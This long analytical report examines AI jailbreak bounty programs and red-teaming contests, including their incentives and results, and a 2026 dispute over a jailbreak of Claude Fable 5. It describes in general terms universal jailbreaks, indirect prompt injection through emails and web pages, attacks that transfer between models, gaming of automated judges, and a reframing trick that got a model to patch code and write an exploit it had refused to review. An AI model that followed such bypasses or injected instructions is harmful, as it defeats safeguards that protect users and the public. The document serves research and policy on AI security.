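A newcomer with no loyalty bonus would get $149,500 for the same report, $22,425 less. This gives newcomers some reason to report minor flaws first and save an exceptional one until they reach a higher tier. But waiting raises the expected payout only if the chance of losing the flaw to another finder or a routine update is below about 13 percent. The incentive to wait is much stronger under GitHub's two tiers, where waiting could raise the expected payout even with a 60 percent chance of losing a critical flaw.

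OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had received but not yet rewarded. For bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, it promised to pay the difference, including any loyalty award. The policy also matters for future raises, because a finder who expects rewards to quadruple soon has less reason to delay a report if the developer is likely to make up the difference. The protection is incomplete, since a finder paid 31 days before the announcement gets nothing extra.

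One month is too short to show whether the raise has brought in better findings, and other changes will complicate the comparison. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, and researchers from the outside firm Cathedral will join them for the next internal search, also using OpenAI's models. If this work removes the easier flaws, bounty hunters will need more time to find each remaining one. For example, if their chance of success in a week's work fell by half, a fourfold raise would only double their expected pay.

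The raise could also draw people away from OpenAI's other bounties. When Google raised its top rewards in 2024, experienced finders seem to have shifted to the better-paid targets. OpenAI's announcement concerned only the security program, so finders now have more reason than before to look for conventional vulnerabilities instead of unsafe behaviour by agents.

### Prizes for the first winner

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also make smaller discretionary awards for partial successes. In its July announcement, OpenAI kept the discretionary awards and offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, but left unclear whether it would pay a second winner.

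A prize for only the first winner encourages someone who already has a universal jailbreak to report it quickly, but it is a weaker incentive for someone deciding whether to start looking for one. Suppose an expert thinks that 200 hours of work would give a 10 percent chance of success. If every winner receives $50,000, the expected pay is $25 an hour. If only the first winner is paid, and there is a 40 percent chance that someone else has already won by the time the expert succeeds, the expected pay falls to $15 an hour. Experts with well-paid work elsewhere will be the first to decline. Those who need the money less, or enjoy the challenge, may still take part.

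The rule also makes it harder for the developer to learn how many different ways there are to jailbreak the model. A second jailbreak that exploits a different weakness is still valuable to the developer, but its finder, who isn't paid, has less reason to report it.

Discretionary awards, by contrast, give finders a reason to withhold partial jailbreaks. A finder whose method answers four of the five questions can report it for an unknown amount or keep working on the fifth. If they expect $5,000 for the partial result and see a 20 percent chance of extending the method, continuing is worth $10,000 on average from the main prize alone, and they may still be able to report the partial result if the attempt fails. Reporting early could also lead OpenAI to block the method, which would end their chance of the main prize.

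A universal jailbreak is the right target for a developer that wants to know whether its safeguards can fail on every question. But an attacker with a specific project might need the answer to only one question, and a method that reliably provides it could earn no bounty under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Vetting and secrecy in biology

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology program for their name, affiliation and relevant experience. It also invites people from a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers". The NDA for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered every prompt, model answer, finding and communication.

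Anthropic has explained its own restrictions mainly in terms of workload. In August 2024, it opened applications for a new jailbreak bounty with the post *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. It planned to start with invited participants so that it could refine its process and give timely, constructive feedback, and to widen access later. Participants would also be testing unreleased safeguards, and if they had published a working attack, others could have used it from the day of the launch.

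The focus on biology adds a more obvious reason for vetting and NDAs, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't spell it out. Both the method of a successful jailbreak and the answers it draws from the model are dangerous. Vetting limits who sees them, and an NDA restricts sharing. Vetting also helps a company tell testers from attackers.

These are good reasons to keep a working method and its output confidential, but weaker reasons for an agreement to cover communications too, because participants then can't compare how OpenAI graded similar partial results.

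Vetting by experience can also turn away talented hobbyists. The critique on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests letting people without credentials prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. This would test the relevant skill more directly than checking affiliations does, but it wouldn't show whether someone can be trusted with weapons information.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack its defences against questions about chemical weapons. It later published some of the results, naming the winners and describing in general terms which strategies had worked.

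### Anthropic's invited and public tests

That public test followed an invited one, and the two had very different results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how each one worked.

| | Invited test, 2024 | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Defence | A prototype that refused too many harmless requests | A later version that refused few |
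| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first person to answer all eight, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the public test, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The borderline method required feeding the model parts of one answer and changing the method substantially for some other questions. The remaining two participants got detailed answers to every question, but without a method that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic added prizes for the two who missed the announced ones, which brought the total to $55,000. One of the winners was a pair,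 which is why HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts four teams.

The results can't establish that opening the test to everyone brought in finders whom the invitations had missed, because too much else changed between the two tests. The invited testers faced a prototype that blocked so many requests that Anthropic considered it impractical to deploy, and a system that refuses more is usually harder to break. The public test had fewer questions, all about chemical weapons, so a single method may have had to work on a narrower range of requests.

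Participants in the public test also had an automated grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic noted that a real attacker would have no such help and would need to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to suspicious accounts and blocked new attacks. Participants could also read Anthropic's paper describing the defence.

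The financial incentives also differed. Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until 5 February, two days after the test opened. All four successes came after the announcement, but so did most of the test, so the effect of the prizes can't be separated from the effect of practice. The number of participants is also hard to compare. Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the total may leave out people who tried that question and failed.

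The difference could be due to chance. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of about 0.8 per 3,000 hours. If jailbreaks were found independently at that rate, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44 percent of the time. Counting the borderline case as a second success lowers this to about 20 percent, which is still too high to rule out chance.

The public test is more useful for interpreting a clean result. If Anthropic had ended the test after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to find a universal jailbreak. A report that counted only universal jailbreaks would also have left out two people who got detailed answers to all eight questions, even though someone who wanted those answers would not have cared whether the method was universal.

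### Higher rewards and newer classifiers

Anthropic's rewards rose as it improved its defences. In May 2025 it launched a bounty of up to $25,000 covering new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The program began with bug finders from the earlier program and accepted applications from people with experience in red-teaming or jailbreaks. Testing ended on 18 May, and on 22 May the participants moved to a new invitation-only program for Claude Opus 4. By mid-2026 the maximum reward was $35,000.

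The rise in the reward from $15,000 to $35,000 may not have made the work more attractive. If a better defence doubles the hours needed for a given chance of success, the reward must double to keep expected pay per hour the same. Anthropic hasn't published the submissions or hours for each version in a form that shows whether higher rewards attracted more capable finders.

In May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public platforms. According to the Forum critique, it promised to contact people with successful submissions within seven days but did not explicitly offer a reward. These reports can alert Anthropic to some published jailbreaks, but not to those that their finders keep private.

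Results for a newer generation of classifiers look stronger. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute first check on every exchange, which passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier that reads the request and the answer together. In 1,700 hours of testing, participants found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, based on 198,000 attempts.

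That rate depends heavily on how people test. The figures work out to about 116 attempts an hour, or one every 31 seconds, so many attempts were probably automated or small variations. A tester who ran twice as many hopeless variations would halve the rate without making the system any safer. Anthropic's summary omits who the testers were and what they could earn.

Besides getting past a classifier, an attacker needs the model to stay capable. Anthropic found that some jailbreaking methods lowered the model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. Other methods did less damage, and Anthropic expects attackers to develop ones that preserve more of the model's ability. A bounty that checks only whether the model answered could pay as much for a jailbreak that impairs the model as for one that leaves it fully capable, though the second is far more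 dangerous. Anthropic's public test partly avoided this problem by comparing each answer with one from a model without safeguards and requiring it to contain enough of the same detail.

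## Open jailbreak competitions and who wins them

Anthropic's public test in February 2025 was partly a competition because it had set questions and a closing date. A full competition also has a leaderboard and a fixed prize pool. The organiser therefore knows the cost in advance, whereas a developer that pays for each valid report does not. Where entrants share the pool, each extra success reduces the payout for the others.

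Competitions remove some of the uncertainty that puts people off bounties. In 2025 the security startup Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a contest in attacking AI agents. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the prizes were listed in advance, automated judges gave instant feedback, and entrants could appeal to a human expert. Entrants learned almost at once whether a submission would be accepted, instead of waiting weeks for triage.

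### The large public events

Public jailbreak contests date from 2023, when the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, held its first Generative Red Team exercise. The same year, 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for a contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). They could attempt ten challenges and choose among three models.

Gray Swan has since run a series of larger contests with cash prizes. It published the totals for the first one, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the contest on agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page.

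| Gray Swan contest | Entrants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, September–October 2024 | 631 | 25 | 100,000 | Not given (10,000 submissions) | $40,000 |
| Agents, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

OpenAI's contest in August 2025 targeted gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and attack on their own computer. Infosecurity Magazine put the prize fund at $500,000. The contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it rewarded "novel" flaws. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants but only about 600 ranked entries. Teams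 explain some of that gap, but many people presumably signed up and never submitted anything. Ten teams won, including one from the company Holistic AI. An equal split of the prize fund would have given each team $50,000.

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest on indirect prompt injection that offered $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and that new scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November.

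### Five entrants with the same score

Entrants in the 2025 agent contest earned one leaderboard point for each combination of task and model they broke. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five all finished on 924 points, so speed decided their order. The contest had 44 tasks and 22 models, and 924 is 44 times 21. The five had therefore probably broken every combination that counted, with one model, perhaps a late addition, left out of the ranking.

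If so, any one of the five alone could have shown that all 21 models could fail on every task. The nearly 2,000 other entrants added nothing to that result, although they may have found different ways to cause the same failures.

The top ten entrants, half a percent of the field, scored 8,955 points between them, which is at least 14 percent of all successes. They also won about $53,700, or 31 percent of the prize money. Only 161 people won anything, and the winners outside the top ten averaged about $780 each.

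The leaders seem to have accounted for a larger share of successes against the harder models. Entrants recorded 1,613 successes against the most resistant one, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each of the top five broke it on all 44 tasks, they supplied at least 220, or 14 percent. The same number would be 4 percent of the 4,951 successes against the least resistant model, Llama 3.3. These shares are rough because the totals may include repeated successes by the same person, which earned no points.

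### Persistence and skill

Activity was even more concentrated in the late-2025 contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 of 464 entrants accounted for about 88 percent of attempts and about the same share of successes.

Because the two shares match, the top 50 apparently succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else, about 3 percent of the time. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the others averaged 79 attempts and two or three successes. Persistence could therefore explain much of their lead. But skilled entrants may have spent more time on difficult models, which would lower their success rate. Also, the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes.

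A few people supply most of the successes, but their totals could reflect either a rare skill or just more free time. Looking at which attacks also worked on another model helps distinguish the two.

### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked far more widely than the rest.

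| Model the attack first beat | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The 44 attacks on Opus were less than 2 percent of the collection but probably the most valuable part for a developer. A thousand more successful attacks on Qwen3 VL might have revealed nothing about how to break Opus. This is good evidence that a few difficult findings are worth more than many easy ones, although 44 is a small number. Entrants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may make attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately.

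The earlier agent contest had a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one attack template that worked on many tasks with only the request changed. The template made Gemini 1.5 Flash fail on 58 percent of them and Llama 3.3 on 33 percent. Zou (2025) said in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, that 15 to 50 percent of attacks transfer between models.

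The Kaggle contest provides only one example of an attack transferring to another model. Durner, who spoke at the contest's closing workshop, reported that one team's finding also worked on o4-mini, which OpenAI hosts itself. Someone could therefore develop an attack at home, where no company is watching, and then use it against a commercial service.

### What casual entrants add

A competition can collect many successful attacks that barely differ from one another. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One person submitted all 63 entries in the largest group, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four groups also came from one person each, and the other came from nine people.

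An experiment with automated attack tools suggests a reason to distrust a contest's headline total. In *PIPETTE* (2026), researchers used two tools to attack the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successes, 7,132 attacks from one and 4,282 from the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that new attacks then hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tests, compared with 11 of 40 for the smaller one. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few techniques in different words. This is only an analogy for contests, since people may vary their attacks more than these tools do.

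The 414 entrants outside the top 50 in the late-2025 contest produced about 1,000 successes. These casual entrants added variety if many of their successes used methods that the top 50 had missed, but the published analysis doesn't report their successes separately.

A stronger argument for open entry is that it finds skilled people whom nobody would have thought to invite. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Suppose five people in a crowd of 2,000 are exceptionally talented, but their CVs don't show it. An organiser who invites 50 people at random has a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the five. In an open contest, all five can enter, and the organiser can then identify them from the leaderboard.

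The top ten in Gray Swan's agent contest earned fast-tracked job interviews, and Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, says the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI labs, in which vetted people work under non-disclosure agreements. If winners move into this private work and stop entering public contests, the public field will get weaker. Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, but he attributes this to the technical skill that attacking agents requires.

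Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of over 23,000 people who think differently from any internal team. But 50 people did most of the work in late 2025, so the network's size is a poor guide to how much testing a model will get.

Automation may also make a large volume of attacks less valuable. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker had a higher average success rate than the human entrants on scenarios from that contest, but cautions that this doesn't make it better than people in general. If software can supply large numbers of ordinary attacks, contests will be useful mainly for finding unusual ideas and new talent.

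### Reusing attacks and aiming at the judge

Contestants have themselves described reusing attacks. A contestant known as Clovis Mint, one of the five who tied on 924 points, told Croft that one general approach to a task worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clovis Mint tried variations on that model for several hours without success, then started again with a different approach and succeeded in ten minutes.

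The scoring encouraged this. An approach that worked on all 21 models earned 21 points for a task, while a second approach to the same task earned nothing. Entrants therefore had little reason to look for another approach until the first failed, though a developer would want to know about both. Wyatt Walls, who came second, called the competition "a race" and said the winning prompts were not best practice.

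Some entrants satisfied the automated judges without doing what the task intended. One task was to make an agent answer in French against its instructions, and an entrant passed by getting it to repeat a single French word that is almost the same in English. Another was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and an entrant passed by convincing it that the price was fair. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these as examples but doesn't estimate how common such cases were, so an unknown share of the 62,000 successes is doubtful. The organisers applied a stricter judge before turning the best attacks into a benchmark.

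A scoring rule can also reward something that real attackers don't care about. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. Entrants had reason to shorten attacks that already worked, and perhaps to hold back their shortest version until it was too late for anyone to beat it. The paper doesn't report whether they did.

Rewarding originality should produce more variety. The Kaggle contest asked for novel flaws and limited each entry to five distinct findings. For a small contest at DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the most interesting attacks. But judging originality takes expert time, so it would be difficult to do for tens of thousands of successful attacks.

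### Hard targets and late submissions

In the agent contest, the two most resistant models drew the most attempts, even though every success earned the same point. They drew about 119,000 and 110,000 attempts, against 76,000 for the least resistant model. The most resistant model took an average of 68 attempts per success, and the least resistant took 15. Entrants had to break every model to place high on the leaderboard, which seems to have kept the leaders working on the difficult ones.

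The late-2025 contest had the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 drew about 12,000 attempts, below the average of 21,000 per model. People may have moved on from Opus after a few failures. They weren't avoiding it because of its reputation, since Gray Swan had hidden the models' names.

Few people succeed against a well-defended target. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), 23 teams beat a small model protected by one defence, but only three beat the same model with all the defences together. No team beat a stronger model with all the defences. As in any contest where no one succeeds, the few people able to beat the system may not have entered.

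The idea that entrants save attacks until late is inferred from the incentives, and none of these contests provides a documented case. Most of Gray Swan's rules in the agent contest penalised delay. Speed broke ties, the first person to beat a model on every new task won $300, and only the first 15,000 successes counted towards a shared pool. In the late-2025 contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, without the late burst that would be expected if many people had been saving attacks for the end.

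An entrant might still save an attack for another contest. The security company CrowdStrike ran a $100,000 challenge that ended on 29 September 2026, three weeks before Gray Swan launched a $300,000 one. Anyone whose method worked in both had a reason to skip the smaller contest if they feared that entering it would reveal the method to developers.

### From contest scores to deployed systems

A successful attack in a contest proves that a model can fail in a particular way, but the success rate is much harder to apply to a product that people use. In the late-2025 contest, entrants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally protect their models. But each attack had only one turn to work, while a real attacker might be able to adapt over several. Dziemian and colleagues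 warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

An average rate also hides large differences between tasks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time overall, but all the successes came from 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. A company that uses the model for one purpose needs to know whether its own case resembles one of those 13. Even a low rate can matter at scale. If an agent read 1,000 malicious emails and each had a 0.5 percent chance of working, five would work on average.

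### Experts with better options

Contests are cheap because most entrants work for nothing. The 2025 agent contest cost less than $3 in prizes per success. In a study described in *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts recruited through a specialist company spent 144 hours attacking AI agents. They succeeded 386 times at a total cost of about $20,000, or about $52 per success. The targets were different, so the contest wasn't necessarily better value.

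The hired team cost about $139 an hour, although the company presumably kept part of that. The highest earner in the agent contest won $9,262, or about 67 hours' pay at that rate. An expert who could earn close to that rate elsewhere would have needed to finish near the top of the leaderboard, and quickly, to earn as much per hour from the contest.

Someone who already has a powerful private method has even less reason to enter. Gray Swan gives the attack data to sponsoring labs to help them improve their models, so using the method in a contest could destroy its value. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biology jailbreak is more than five times what the highest earner won. Someone whose method qualified would do better to report it to OpenAI, and someone with a still better use for it might neither report it nor enter a contest. This explanation of who stays out is plausible but untested.

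Contests have one advantage for finders who dislike secrecy. The agent contest required entrants to keep their attacks private only until 30 days after it ended, whereas the labs' biology bounties impose non-disclosure agreements. The contest closed on 6 April 2025, and on 8 May Walls published a thread explaining some of the winning attacks.

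## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak reports of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report by researchers at Amazon led the US government to put export controls on an AI model for the first time. The report did not reach officials through a bounty or contest. Days earlier, Anthropic had launched the model and cited a bounty as evidence that its safeguards were hard to break.

Anthropic released the same model in two forms. A small number of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The main danger of a Fable 5 jailbreak was that it might give anyone Mythos 5's hacking ability.

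### Testing before the launch

Anthropic's 9 June launch post confirms the press reports that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media, citing the system card, reported that the 1,000 hours were an estimate and that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a specific task. The launch post does not mention these two jailbreaks.

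Anthropic also used an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and none worked. These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern known methods and simple tasks.

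Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks during a brief testing window. A small expert team therefore seems to have got further in days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours. Better access, as well as skill, may explain the difference. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government testers non-public versions of its systems and data about its classifiers, which bounty participants may not have had.

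### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. As evidence, Pliny offered screenshots on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with the model's purported hidden instructions.

In its reply, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic distinguished the model's own refusals from its classifiers. People can often persuade a model to answer a request it first refused, but the classifiers are separate systems that keep working when the model complies. Anthropic said Pliny had overcome only refusals, and that a review of recent usage had found no case of anyone getting past the classifiers to truly dangerous material.

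Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders could not check its usage review. But screenshots of publicly available information are weak evidence of a dangerous bypass. The episode is also weak evidence of adverse selection. If Anthropic was right, Pliny had no serious flaw to report. Even if the flaw was serious, a larger bounty might have made no difference, because Pliny objects to secrecy on principle.

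### How the Amazon report reached Washington

Amazon is an unusual finder because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. A person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had alerted the government to a jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays this account and Amazon's response that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

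Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, also reports that Jassy phoned the White House, but could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first contacted Anthropic. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic mentions only Amazon in its timeline.

The export control directive reached Anthropic on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

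Anthropic had nevertheless seen a written report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and asked Katie Moussouris, the former HackerOne policy chief who now runs Luta Security, to review the report. Kahn attributes it to Amazon, while the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a passage describing it as the White House's report. A written report from the White House before 12 June would undercut the complaint about verbal evidence.

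An unnamed source cited by Kahn thought bringing in Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a political opponent, might have helped provoke the controls. If so, Anthropic had the report before the directive arrived. But the public accounts do not show whether Amazon went to Anthropic or the government first.

### The alleged refusal to fix it

On 13 June David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, and that officials had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had declined. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

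Anthropic does not say in its statement, or in the longer account it published on 30 June, whether Amodei turned down such a request. It argues in the statement that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people use. CNAS writes more neutrally that Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access".

The two sides may be describing the same conversation. A company that saw the behaviour as harmless could decline to withdraw its model, and officials could reasonably call that a refusal. The directive came only three days after the launch, and Anthropic later needed about two weeks to prepare a new classifier with the government, so it probably could not have completed a full fix before 12 June. It could, however, have withdrawn the model temporarily.

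### How serious the bypass was

Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. The government may also have had another motive. According to Semafor's source, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the severity of the controls is weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

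According to Anthropic, several models weaker than Fable 5 found the same vulnerabilities as in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Moussouris reached a similar conclusion. Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but produced patches for them when the researchers approached it differently. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. She accepted that an attacker could use this method to locate flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. But she considered finding, fixing and testing the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

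Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, though it had chosen her as the reviewer. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, calling on the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. The letter shows that many specialists thought the response excessive, but probably few of them had seen the report.

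Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that an attacker gained little from these particular results, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could let an attacker do. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as relatively simple, and both weak and strong models can find simple vulnerabilities. A more demanding test would use code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe a test of this kind.

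It also describes the behaviour as routine defensive work, which fits the patches better than the exploit. Exploit development is among the activities Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block, according to the list of uses it published after the redeployment. If the model did write a working exploit, the safeguards failed, even though this gave attackers nothing new.

### The bounty's result and the Amazon report

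A narrow bypass is consistent with the bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak. The bounty also found two task-specific jailbreaks, so readers of the full result should have expected more. At a rate of two per 1,000 hours, 100 people who each spent ten hours on the released model would together have had an 86 percent chance of finding at least one. This assumes they were as capable as the bounty's participants and each discovery was independent.

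The launch post warned that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, but it left out the narrow ones. That omission made such an outcome more surprising than it should have been.

The case shows that a report can have large consequences without appearing in a bounty's records, but not that Amazon withheld the flaw because the bounty's terms were poor. The test results predate the launch, and Amazon's researchers may not have found the bypass until afterwards. A five-figure reward is also trivial to a company of Amazon's size, and nothing suggests that it tried to sell the method. Amazon's outside option, which very few finders have, was to take its concern directly to the White House with a good chance of getting a response.

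Even if the report never entered the bounty program's records, it did reach Anthropic, so the developer knew about the flaw. Adverse selection would explain the case much better if Amazon had known of a severe flaw, compared the available routes and rejected the bounty because of its reward or rules. No public account describes such a decision.

The public also learned of this episode because somebody told the government. A finder who quietly sold a universal jailbreak would cause no comparable public dispute, so the absence of a dispute over a sale in June 2026 is not evidence that nobody sold one.

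### The new classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. CyberScoop reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic's weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Fable 5 came back online the next day. Bove (2026) called this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

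The classifier's success rate of over 99 percent applies only to Amazon's specific technique, not to variations on it. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Amazon had bypassed the old safeguards, so CAISI's assessment supports the view that a strong defence can still have one narrow bypass.

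Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was partly right, since the fix caused more false alarms in ordinary coding.

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and had already made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as intrusions into this margin, though it is doubtful that the exploit in Amazon's report fits that description.

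Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of malicious requests but flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmless. Anthropic did not publish the actual increase in false alarms.

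Some of this burden falls on finders. Anthropic lists bug bounty work and penetration testing among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block until the company can better identify legitimate users. Someone looking for flaws in another company's software may therefore have to use a weaker model or get special access.

### Grading the bypass on Anthropic's scale

The dispute over severity also led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft its scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills. The public accounts show roughly how Amazon's method would score on each criterion.

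| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results that speed up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets or types of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but apparently one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | A working attack with little effort or skill | Probably high, since Moussouris found the method simple |
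| Discoverability | A technique that anyone can easily obtain | Low while confidential, high once the press had described it |

Each level of the scale, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is graded 0, however easy or widely known it is. The report that led to Fable 5 being offline for almost three weeks would therefore probably start at the lowest level.

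Graders can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has no near-term fix, or if it produces a result that is serious on its own, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. If officials had accepted Moussouris's view that the bypass could not be fixed, they could have used it to argue for a higher level. However, she argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

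The rule against lowering a level limits one way a developer can play down a jailbreak, but it doesn't limit how the developer chooses the original scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate severity. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them.

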